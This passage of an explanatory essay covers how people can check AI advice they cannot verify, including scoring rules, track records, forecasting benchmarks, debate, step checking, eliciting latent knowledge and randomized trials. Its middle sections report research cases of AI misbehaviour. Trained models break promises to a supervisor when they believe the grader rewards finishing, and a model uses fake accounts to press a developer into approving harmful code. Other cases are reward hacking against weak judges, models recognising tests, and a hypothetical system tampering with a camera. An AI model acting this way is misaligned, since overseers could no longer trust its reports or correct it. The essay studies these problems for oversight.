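Random choice alone isn't enough, since in the middle row the adviser still earns more by lying. In the last row, each payment is divided by the probability of choosing that project, which cancels out the effect of her influence over the charity's choice. For an honest adviser, the expected payment is 0.9 × (0.76/0.9) + 0.1 × (0.91/0.1) = 0.76 + 0.91. Her forecast for A affects her expected payment as much as her forecast for B, so she does best to be honest about both.

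In this example, the randomness lowers the charity's chance of success from 60% to 55%. The charity could run B, the less promising project, only 1% of the time, but would then have to multiply the payment for B by 100. A cautious adviser might not treat a 1% chance of a huge payment as equal to a modest certain one. The charity must also keep its commitment to run B when the draw selects it, even if everyone thinks A is better.

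*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) suggests a way round this. Advisers forecast a proxy for each action's result. The decision-maker can observe every proxy whichever action she takes, so she is free to choose the best action. For example, a drug company could run a small laboratory test on each of two drugs and pay for accurate forecasts of both tests, whichever drug it then develops. But it would then be relying on a surrogate outcome, as pelacarsen's developers did.

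### Which advisers need random checks?

A simulation with fixed equations isn't rewarded for steering a decision, and neither is a model trained only on records from before anyone used it. The main concerns for their users are selection, sparse data and people's reactions. If an engineer uses a simulation to pick the best of a million designs, she may pick the one that benefits most from the simulation's faults, so she should build and test that design before relying on it.

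Misreporting becomes a concern when an adviser benefits from its score, as a paid expert or a trader in a decision market does. The same may be true of an AI system trained on how accurate its forecasts were for the actions people took on its advice. Such training could favour forecasts that lead people towards predictable outcomes, even if nobody intended it. The theorem shows only that the score wouldn't reliably discourage such a system from misleading its users, not that the system would mislead them.

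The charity could instead pay the adviser for each success. She would then want the charity to choose A, but she would have no reason to say 60% rather than 95%. Her advice may be good enough for someone who only needs to know which option is better, but it doesn't help someone deciding whether either option is worth its cost.

Choosing the action at random in a small share of cases can help with several of these problems at once. Suppose hospital A, whose drug lowers the death rate from 30% to 22.5%, has 10,000 new patients and a model that recommends the drug for all of them. If the hospital withholds the drug from a random 5%, it can estimate the benefit with a standard error of about 2 percentage points. It will also know the probability of each treatment, so it can evaluate other policies without guessing why doctors chose as they did. But about 38 of the 500 untreated patients will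 die who would have lived with the drug, so the hospital should stop withholding it once the answer is clear, and start again only if it has reason to think the effect has changed.

Randomizing only patients for whom the model predicts little difference between the treatments could reduce the harm from assigning some patients the worse one. But it would leave the model's most confident predictions untested, and errors in those would matter most.

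For some actions, even a tiny chance of taking them at random is unacceptable. No government would agree to a 1% chance of releasing a dangerous virus so that it could score an adviser's forecast of the death toll. It can rule out the release before asking for forecasts, but then it can't score the forecast of the death toll and would need some other reason to believe it.

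## Does a good record on checkable questions carry over to uncheckable ones?

When nobody can check a forecast, the usual reason to believe it is that the forecaster has been right about other things. This reason matters most for superhuman advice, meaning AI recommendations whose grounds or consequences human overseers can't evaluate unaided. Suppose an AI system predicts that a new vaccine for infants would halve the rate of dementia in old age. The health ministry's scientists can't follow the reasoning, and a randomized trial would take seventy years. But the system has answered hundreds of other medical questions correctly, and the ministry has to decide how much weight to give that record.

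### Proofs and consequences

Some superhuman work can be trusted even if the model's earlier attempts were all wrong, because the work itself can be checked. In November 2026, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported on his blog, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about the limits of efficient computation that dates from the late 1970s. Both came with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. A mathematician can accept the result without understanding the proofs or trusting the companies, as long as she trusts Lean and makes sure that the statement it checked is the one she cares about.

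Software can come close to this. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in June that AI agents could recreate complex programs without seeing the source code, a job that would take people weeks. Anyone can test the copy by running it alongside the original.

The vaccine's effect on dementia will take seventy years to appear. Some decisions, such as whether to accept a peace offer, happen only once, and if a government accepts, nobody can ever see how the war would have gone if it had refused. In such cases the adviser's record on other questions may be the best evidence available.

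### What 300 clean checks show

Suppose the ministry checks 300 of the system's answers and finds no mistakes. If the system fails on each question independently with probability p, the chance of a clean record is

(1 − p)^300.

A system with a 1% failure rate would have about a 4.9% chance of passing every check. A system with a higher rate would be even less likely to pass, so the ministry can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. For any large number n of checks without a failure, the upper limit at this confidence level is roughly 3/n. Showing that a system fails less than once in 10,000 questions therefore takes about 30,000 checks without a failure, which is a demanding requirement when a single failure could be a disaster.

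The checks also have to be independent. If the 300 questions cover ten topics, and the system gets each topic either all right or all wrong, the ministry has only ten independent checks, and the limit rises to 26%.

Above all, the limit applies only to questions drawn from the same source as the 300. Suppose a system is always right on routine questions and wrong on half of the hard ones. If one checkable question in 200 is hard, the system has a 47% chance of getting all 300 right. If half of the uncheckable questions are hard, it will be wrong on a quarter of all uncheckable questions. Checkable questions do tend to differ from uncheckable ones, because most of them settle quickly, come up often and have outcomes that are easy to measure.

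### How good are AI forecasters?

Forecasting tournaments provide the most detailed records for AI advice about the future. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptionally accurate past predictions. It scores them by the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. In the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model scored 0.101 and the superforecasters scored 0.081. The institute projected that AI would catch up in late 2026.

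AI systems caught up with superforecasters slightly earlier than expected. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed several systems that were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets. These questions often concern events with no close precedent.

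Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts all date from 2024. This is a fair point, and the institute planned a new round for the autumn. But the forecasting platform Metaculus pits AI systems against current professionals, and the results there are similar. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the scores of a team of bots against the professionals, where zero means that they did equally well:

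| Season | Bots' score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The latest gap between the professionals and the bots is far too small to distinguish from chance, although four of the ten professionals each beat every bot. In August, AI agents held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*).

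AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. But Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out that only a fraction of ForecastBench's questions have resolved, mostly those with the shortest time horizons. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, also found that ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price on its market questions, and that none of the 527 forecasters it had tested by August had beaten that price by more than chance could explain. A forecaster can therefore do well on these questions by staying close to the market price. Good scores on them don't help the ministry, which has no market price for its question about vaccines and dementia and wants to know whether to believe the system when it disagrees with everyone else.

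### Harder questions

A ministry needs to know what would happen if it acted, and skill at ordinary forecasting may not extend to that. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI systems about a year earlier and found they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. A conditional question asks, for example, how likely a recession is if the Democrats win the next election. Even a perfect answer wouldn't give the effect of a Democratic victory, since a weak economy could affect both who wins and whether a recession follows. The experts Alexander spoke to expected conditional forecasting to improve gradually as models get more capable, but thought AI systems were still worse at it than top superforecasters.

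Longer horizons also make questions harder, and forecasters' records may not even show which of them to believe about the distant future. In 2022 the institute asked superforecasters and subject experts about threats to humanity. By mid-2025, 38 of the short-term questions had resolved, and the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate. Their records therefore give no reason to choose between their median estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, which were 0.38% for the superforecasters and 3% for the AI experts.

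Experiments on training are more encouraging. In 2024 Peter Hase and colleagues trained language models only on easy questions, such as school science, and tested them on hard ones, such as college-level science. These models usually improved 70% to 100% as much as models trained on hard questions. This suggests that people who can grade only easy questions could still train a model to answer hard ones well.

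Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied a related problem in 2023. They wanted to know what happens when a strong model learns from a teacher weaker than itself, as a superhuman system would if people trained it. They had a small model label examples, mistakes included, and trained GPT-4 on the labels. They then measured how much of the possible improvement survived:

share of gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (score with correct labels − teacher's score).

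If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 70%, and the student would have scored 80% with correct labels, it has recovered half the gap. On standard language tasks, GPT-4 came close to the level of GPT-3.5 with a teacher at the level of the much older GPT-2 and a technique that encouraged GPT-4 to trust its own confident answers. But the student typically recovered only about a tenth of the gap when the task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, which is closer to giving advice than most of the other tasks.

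The researchers in both studies knew the right answers to the hard questions, which they needed to mark the results. Their models had also been pretrained on a great deal of text by people who could answer such questions, so the training in the studies may mostly have brought out knowledge the models already contained. No such text exists for questions beyond human ability.

### New circumstances

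A record can also mislead because the world changes. Alexander writes that top forecasters, human and AI, have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of mathematical challenges, by the end of the year, and it has since solved one. That miss alone proves little, since unlikely events sometimes happen, but a run of misses in the same direction is harder to attribute to luck. The pattern is what one would expect if forecasters had learned how fast things usually change and then had to forecast something faster, though some experts Alexander mentions don't think there is a problem.

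Like the bank's predictions of default, superhuman advice could change the conditions in which the adviser built its record. The developer is also likely to replace the adviser long before the first infants grow old.

### A system that can tell when it is graded

In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to forty times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Even a long record of passed laboratory tests could not show how much the cars polluted on the road.

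An AI system could behave in a similar way without anyone intending it. Developers train many models by reinforcement learning. An automated grader scores what the model does, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that aims at what they want and a model that aims at whatever the grader rewards will have identical records, like hospitals A and B, and telling them apart requires an intervention.

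In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed what models believed. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from several points in one reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts in which the grader rewarded finishing tasks at any cost, while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. For a second copy, they swapped the two preferences. Then they gave both copies a coding task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could complete the task only by breaking that promise.

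| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended far more than the early version's on what the grader appeared to want. In the second column, it broke 9% of its promises, compared with 24% for the early version. An overseer who openly graded the models for honesty would have preferred the late version based on its record.

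The late version also responded more to its beliefs about the grader in a test that tempted it to falsify regulatory reports. In a larger set of tests on harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, the grader's preferences influenced the model more as training went on. When the documents instead set users' preferences against those of OpenAI's leaders and left out the grader, the balance changed comparatively little, so the later versions hadn't simply become more responsive to whatever they had read. On two of the four main coding tests, though, the evidence for an increase was mixed. The results show that training can push a model toward acting on its beliefs about the grader, and that an ordinary score wouldn't reveal this change. But because the models had no safety training, the results can't show how often a released model would act this way.

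Outsiders have had the same trouble interpreting good behaviour in newer models. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve harmful code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagreed about whether the cause was improved training or the models recognizing the tests.

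### Judging a claim that nobody can test

In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic made an argument of this kind about its own systems. It concluded that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (ones that pursue goals their developers didn't intend) was low. Nobody can test this directly without waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens, so Anthropic divided the claim into smaller ones. It argued, for example, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, partly because of experience with earlier models and partly because of its tests of the current ones. Among the report's limitations, Anthropic lists that experience with earlier models may not carry over to more capable ones, and that a model might pass the tests only because it recognizes them as tests.

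Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on behalf of METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of their training or Anthropic's safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed no conclusions.

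METR has repeatedly agreed with Anthropic's conclusions but criticized the case for them. Reviewing the company's February report on whether its models could automate research, METR (2026) accepted that the risk was very low but said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It found that the staff survey the report relied on was too small and too coarse, and that the summary had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR was more convinced by its own tests of the model and by the absence of any public sign that the model had automated a field. In November, after METR had received much more access to private data, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again judged the risk low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's threshold for an early warning.

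A model's limited ability is a good reason to expect little harm from it. A superhuman adviser no longer has that limit, so to trust its advice the ministry would have to rely on the parts of the argument that METR found weakest.

Cotra, who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' safety claims are still too vague to confirm or refute. She wants companies and outside evaluators to publish the underlying evidence so that other scientists can judge it without relying on the evaluator's opinion.

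### The case for trusting the record

People often act on advice they can't check, and the adviser's record is often their best reason for doing so. An engineer may say that a bridge will last 120 years, though she has never seen one of her bridges last that long. Planning a pension and choosing a site for nuclear waste require the same kind of trust. Many human advisers have no record. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recalls how the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that eminent analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going, and began to wonder what the word "expert" meant. There is better evidence of accuracy for an AI system with thousands of scored forecasts than for most people who advise governments.

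There is also a good reason to expect accuracy on checkable questions to carry over to uncheckable ones. A system that forecasts elections, prices and the results of economic experiments probably doesn't use a separate method for each. Alexander reports that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind systems built for forecasting, which suggests that much of the skill comes from general ability. If that ability rests on a sound understanding of how the world works, it should also apply to questions nobody can check. Astronomers trust Newton's laws to predict the return of a comet in two thousand years because the laws have worked in the cases they could check, and the reason they worked still holds.

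The ministry also has to compare the system with its own scientists, whose predictions about dementia seventy years from now can't be checked either. If the system has predicted more accurately than they have at every time horizon tested, ignoring it means relying on the weaker forecaster.

This is a strong argument that the system is competent, but a much weaker one that it will use its competence in the same way when nobody can grade the answer. Other engineers can inspect an engineer's calculations, and her motives are familiar. A system that understands the world better will probably also be better at recognizing which of its answers people can check, so its record becomes harder to interpret as its advice becomes more valuable.

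Forecasters can at least measure how a system's accuracy falls as it predicts further ahead. They could compare its accuracy on questions that resolve in a month, a year and five years, and see whether its errors grow steadily or suddenly. For questions about actions, Alexander describes an experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute using *Freeciv*, a computer game in which players build civilizations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times, then compare the decision's actual effect with the forecast. If a system forecasts such effects well fifty turns ahead but no better than chance at two hundred, the ministry would have a reason to doubt its advice about the distant future, even if its one-year forecasts had a good record.

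## How can people check advice before its consequences arrive?

The health ministry can't wait seventy years to find out whether the infant vaccine prevents dementia, and the AI system's record on other questions is only limited reassurance. But the ministry can look for errors in the advice by comparing the system's answers with each other, asking a second system to criticize them, checking the reasoning, or testing predictions that can be checked sooner. For some decisions, it can also follow the advice in randomly chosen cases and see what happens.

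### Answers that contradict each other

Suppose a forecaster gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup but only a 40% chance of getting past the group stage. At least one of these numbers is wrong, because a team can't win without getting past the group stage. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposes searching for contradictions like this when people can't judge the individual answers.

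Researchers looked for contradictions in the evaluations of Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any human. Rotating or mirroring a chessboard that has no pawns doesn't change who is winning, as long as neither side can castle. But in about one in 1,100 such positions, Leela's evaluations of the original board and the rotated or mirrored one differed by more than 0.5, on a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). In another test, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move, then put the chance at 0% once Black had made that move. An amateur can spot these mistakes but would still lose to Leela, so a contradiction isn't always a reason to prefer a human's advice.

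Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, list ten rules that probabilities must obey. One of them is

P(A) = P(A | B) × P(B) + P(A | not B) × (1 − P(B)).

Suppose the system estimates an 80% chance that the vaccine will halve dementia. The ministry then asks for the chance that protection against infection will last more than twenty years, and the system estimates 50%. It puts the chance of halving dementia at 90% if protection lasts and 30% if it doesn't. These answers imply 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 60%, which contradicts the 80%. The ministry now knows that at least one of the estimates is wrong, but not which one. For example, the original 80% would be right if the chance of lasting protection were 83% instead of 50%.

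Paleka and colleagues measure the size of a contradiction by how much money someone could make from it. If a forecaster gives each of two parties a 60% chance of winning an election, a bookmaker can sell it a bet on each party that pays $1 if that party wins, at 60 cents per bet. The bookmaker collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1, so he makes at least 20 cents whoever wins.

Researchers tested language models from 2024 and found many contradictions in their forecasts. In more than half of the tests on an event and its opposite, o1-mini's answers were at least as inconsistent as giving one a 50% chance and the other 60%. Models that broke the rule for conditional probabilities more often tended to forecast less accurately, with a correlation of 0.92 on one set of questions and 0.71 on another. Violations of some other rules were much less informative about accuracy. Adjusting a model's forecasts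 to remove contradictions didn't reliably make them more accurate.

Passing these tests is weak evidence that the answers are right. A forecaster who says 50% to everything passes several of them. A false theory can also be coherent. An adviser who wrongly thought that hospital A worked like hospital B could give answers that all fit together and still advise hospital A to withdraw a drug that saves lives there.

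### Two systems argue

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a way for people to judge questions too hard for them. Two equally capable AI systems argue for different answers, a person decides which one has won, and training rewards the winner. The judge needn't follow all the reasoning, because each side has an incentive to find and explain the other's weakest point. If the case for the vaccine drew on a thousand studies, for example, the opponent might point out that the most important one compared healthy volunteers with hospital patients. The ministry's scientists could confirm this in an afternoon, even if they would never have found it themselves. The researchers hoped that false claims would be harder to defend than to refute, which would make honesty the best strategy.

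Recent experiments suggest that debate somewhat improves people's judgments. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people chose between two statements about little-known scientific developments. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised the share who chose correctly from 41% to 58%. When a single AI system argued for one of the answers, accuracy didn't improve (51% before and 49% after). *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a similar contrast for claims about COVID-19, with a gain of 6.9% from debate and none from a single adviser.

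Still, 58% is only a little better than tossing a coin. A weighted vote combining several people's judgments raised accuracy from 46% to 65%. When the judges were AI models, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though the drop could be chance.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer a partial explanation in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They paired stronger models with weaker judges on programming and logic problems, and debate helped in three of the five pairs. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarizing them. The judges then accepted fewer wrong answers. Nearly all the benefit came from the first critique, so the ministry may not need a long exchange.

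The main worry about debate is that the more persuasive side may win even when it is wrong. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had AI systems write debates about detective puzzles. In most of them, one side used a rhetorical trick such as jargon, padding or a logical fallacy. The tricks moved the verdicts of 369 human judges by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whichever side was right. Only 30% of the judges could say which side had used a trick. Speaking order mattered more, as judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second.

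Liu and colleagues told the systems to use these tricks and kept only the versions that had swayed at least one AI judge, so their study shows that people are vulnerable to such tricks, but not that debaters would learn them in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model to solve maths problems, with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to give wrong answers that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when the team trained it on the correct answers.

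In early runs, however, the critic learned to win almost every time by writing very long critiques. The team fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words. They knew the answers to the maths problems, so they could see that the limit worked. In a debate about dementia in the 2090s, nobody could tell whether the rules were favouring the truth. Debate also can't expose a mistake that both sides make, for example because they learned from the same confounded records.

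### Checking the reasoning step by step

Overseers can reward an AI system for its results (outcome supervision) or for each step of its reasoning (process supervision). They can also mix the two, for instance by checking only every fifth step, which *The Critical Horizon* (2026) calls partial supervision.

Researchers have mostly used maths problems to compare feedback on steps with feedback on final answers. In 2022, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues found that both methods led to about the same share of correct final answers on school-level problems, but models given feedback on steps less often reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. The next year, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 800,000 human judgments of individual steps on harder problems and used them to train a grader. It picked a correct solution for 78% of problems, compared with 72% for a grader trained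 on final answers.

Checking the steps of the adviser's argument suits the vaccine question because the ministry doesn't have to wait for the result. It also gives the adviser no reward for a plan that looks successful for reasons nobody understands. But the ministry has to reject good advice if its scientists can't follow the argument, and superhuman advice may often be too hard for them to follow.

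Small chances of error also add up over a long argument. If each of 20 steps has an independent 98% chance of being right, there is a one-in-three chance that at least one is wrong. People may not look hard enough to find the mistake. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes how difficult it is to give useful help to people judging an AI system they know is usually right. Paying experts to check every step is expensive, so developers train models to do it. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that these models can be biased, and that a system in training can learn to exploit their mistakes.

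An argument can also fail without containing a wrong step. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) studies solutions to science problems that reach the correct answer by a shortcut. A model might find a number by repeatedly narrowing a range and skip the analysis that the problem was meant to test. Only about 42% of the solutions that a step checker flagged as shortcuts really were shortcuts. Similarly, every step in the case for the vaccine might be sound, but the argument might leave out that adults renew their immunity by catching the virus from children. The ministry needs someone to check the argument for omissions as well as errors.

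### The guarded diamond

An AI system may also have important information that it doesn't report. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with a system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system searches through many sequences of actions, predicts what the vault's camera would show after each, and carries out one whose video looks good to people. Some sequences keep the diamond safe, but others let a thief take it and involve tampering with the camera so that it still shows a diamond. To predict that video correctly, the system must in some sense represent the fact that the camera will show a false picture, and the problem is how to get the system to report this.

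The obvious approach is to train the system to answer questions about the diamond, using simple cases in which people know what happened. But the system would do equally well in training whether it reported what it had worked out (a "direct translator") or what a person would conclude from the video (a "human simulator").

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
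|---|---|---|---|
| The system stops the thief | Diamond | "Safe" | "Safe" |
| The thief takes the diamond in full view | Empty stand | "Gone" | "Gone" |
| The thief takes it after secret tampering | Diamond | "Gone" | "Safe" |

People can provide correct answers only for cases like the first two rows, where the translator and the simulator agree. If the trainers sometimes make mistakes, training will even favour the simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes. More cameras would help, but a capable enough system might find plans that make all of them show a misleading picture.

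*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that no training method based only on feedback about a system's behaviour can guarantee honesty, even if the feedback is always correct. The theorem doesn't imply that such training usually fails, and it doesn't rule out methods that examine what happens inside the system.

Some of those methods have made progress. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, found that signals inside test models could distinguish a true denial from an identically worded lie almost perfectly. The method in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) turns a model's internal activity into text. One copy of the model describes the activity, a second copy tries to reconstruct the activity from the description, and training rewards descriptions that make the reconstruction accurate. When researchers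 trained a hidden motive into another model, auditors using these descriptions discovered it 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other tools. However, the descriptions sometimes contained invented details. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that further training can make a similar tool unable to detect the concept people want it to find.

Researchers had given those test models their secrets. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) instead studied models whose developers had trained them to avoid certain facts, though the models still occasionally revealed them. Several methods, including training the models to be honest on unrelated topics, made them more truthful, but none removed every false answer. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes telling a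 model during training how good its evaluator is, then asking it to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. This works only if the model correctly extends the pattern to an evaluator better than any in its training.

Researchers can also check whether a model's actions match its stated predictions. Suppose the system gives the vaccine an 80% chance of halving dementia, but plans just as many care homes for the 2090s as it would without a vaccine. Either the stated probability or the plan probably doesn't reflect its actual expectations. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) develops formal tests for such mismatches, and notes that passing them doesn't prove that a model is truthful. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred models' beliefs from many answers. For the best models, a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive value of the inferred belief.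 This is encouraging for ordinary questions, but a deceptive model could make its actions match its stated predictions.

Even a perfect solution would only ensure that the system reports its conclusions about dementia honestly to the ministry, and those conclusions could still be wrong.

### Predictions that come due sooner

By the 1840s astronomers had known for decades that Uranus was straying from its predicted orbit, and some calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to cause this. As Friedl and colleagues recount, Johann Galle found Neptune in September 1846, about one degree from the calculated position. This was strong evidence for the theory because there would have been little reason to expect a planet there if the theory had been wrong.

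The ministry can ask its adviser for predictions of this kind, with a date and a clear definition of failure. The result should change its confidence according to

odds afterwards = odds before × P(result | advice right) / P(result | advice wrong).

Suppose the ministry thinks the advice is equally likely to be right or wrong. The system predicts that, within five years, vaccinated children will have less of a certain protein in their blood than other children. The ministry's scientists put the chance of this at 90% if the advice is right and 30% if it is wrong. If the prediction comes true, the odds that the advice is right triple, and the probability rises from 50% to 75%. If the prediction fails, the probability falls to 12.5%. Several successes can add up to strong evidence. Even if the ministry had started at 1%, five independent successes like this one would raise the probability to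 71%.

A check is useful only if its result would probably have been different had the advice been wrong. Pelacarsen lowered lipoprotein(a) as predicted, but it would have done so whether or not it prevented heart attacks. It is therefore better for a sceptic than for the adviser to choose which results to predict, because she can choose those on which their theories disagree most.

Some consequences give no early signs that people can check. For example, a vaccine might affect the brain only after sixty years, through a process that leaves no trace in childhood. Checking early predictions also tests an adviser's knowledge better than it tests honesty, since an adviser could tell the truth about everything people will soon see and lie about the rest.

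### Following the advice at random

When a decision comes up often, people can run a randomized trial of the advice itself. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) cites several in medicine, including trials of AI tools that prompt doctors to refer patients for palliative care or epilepsy surgery.

Suppose an AI system recommends a care plan for each patient leaving hospital. At present, 20% of patients return as emergencies within 30 days, and the system predicts that its plans would cut this to 18%. For each patient, a computer chooses at random whether staff follow the system's plan or their own. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

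(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.18 × 0.82) / (0.20 − 0.18)² ≈ 6,000 patients.

If the hospitals discharge 1,000 patients a week, they can enrol the 12,000 they need in 12 weeks. But they shouldn't start by giving half their patients plans that nobody has tried. They could widen the system's use in stages:

| Stage | Whose plan comes from the system | Time | What the hospitals can find out |
|---|---|---|---|
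| 1 | Nobody's, but doctors read the system's plans | 2 weeks | Whether any plans are obviously dangerous |
| 2 | A random 10%, and doctors can overrule it | 5 weeks | Whether there are common serious harms |
| 3 | A random half | 12 weeks | Whether fewer patients return |
| 4 | Everyone's except a random 5% | Indefinitely | Whether the benefit lasts |

In the second stage, 500 patients get the system's plan. If it seriously harms one patient in 100, there is a 99% chance that it will harm at least one of them. The hospitals could stay at 10% for the whole trial to expose fewer people, but they would then need about 32,000 patients and 32 weeks to detect the same benefit. They should also decide in advance when to stop. If the system makes no difference and the hospitals test for a difference at five evenly spaced points, they have about a 14% chance of finding a false effect at least once.

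Testing advice for a whole hospital, such as how to organize its wards, takes more patients. Patients in the same hospital tend to have similar results, so each additional one provides less information. With 200 patients per hospital and a correlation of 0.01 between their results, the trial would need 1 + 199 × 0.01 ≈ 3 times as many patients, or about 36,000 in 180 hospitals.

A randomized trial measures what happens when real staff use the advice, including whether they ignore it. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) reports an online experiment with 35 medical providers in which AI summaries of emergency cases didn't significantly improve decisions unless they came with recommendations. Choosing at random also lets people reward an adviser for honest forecasts, since every option has some chance of being tried.

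Not every decision allows a trial:

- **Unique decisions.** A government can't accept a peace offer in a random half of cases. It might try a one-month ceasefire first, but a ceasefire that holds for a month is weak evidence that a treaty would hold for decades.
- **Irreversible ones.** If scientists release an organism that spreads by itself, even a small test may be permanent.
- **Slow ones.** A trial of the infant vaccine could reveal common side effects within a few years, but its effect on dementia would still take seventy.

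The ministry can still let people learn from the vaccine later by introducing it region by region, in a random order, over ten years. Children born in the same year will then be vaccinated in some regions and not in others. Researchers can compare the two groups for the rest of their lives, and the ministry can stop the programme for later children if problems appear. This won't help the ministry decide today, but a later government could learn from it whether the advice was right.

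### Which errors each method can detect

| Method | What it needs | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency checks | Several related questions | Answers that can't all be right | A false theory that is coherent |
| Debate | A capable opponent, and a judge who can check its objections | Flaws the opponent can explain | Mistakes both sides share, and persuasive tricks |
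| Step-by-step checking | Reasoning that people can follow | A faulty step | Something the argument leaves out |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | A reliable way to learn what the system believes, which nobody has yet | A system that knows better than it says | Honest mistakes |
| Early predictions | Results that would differ if the advice were wrong | A mistaken theory | Errors that show up only later, and selective lying |
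| Randomized use | Many similar cases, tolerable mistakes and quick results | Advice that works worse than current practice | Slow or rare harms, and unfamiliar cases |

Only randomized use measures the effect of following the advice. The other methods detect particular faults, and they detect more when someone deliberately tries to expose them. By searching for chess positions that would make Leela contradict itself, Fluri and colleagues found up to nine times as many serious contradictions as they did by random sampling. Paleka and colleagues suggest using an AI opponent to pick the consistency checks that a forecaster is most likely to fail. The ministry could have the same opponent choose the early predictions and look for gaps in the argument.
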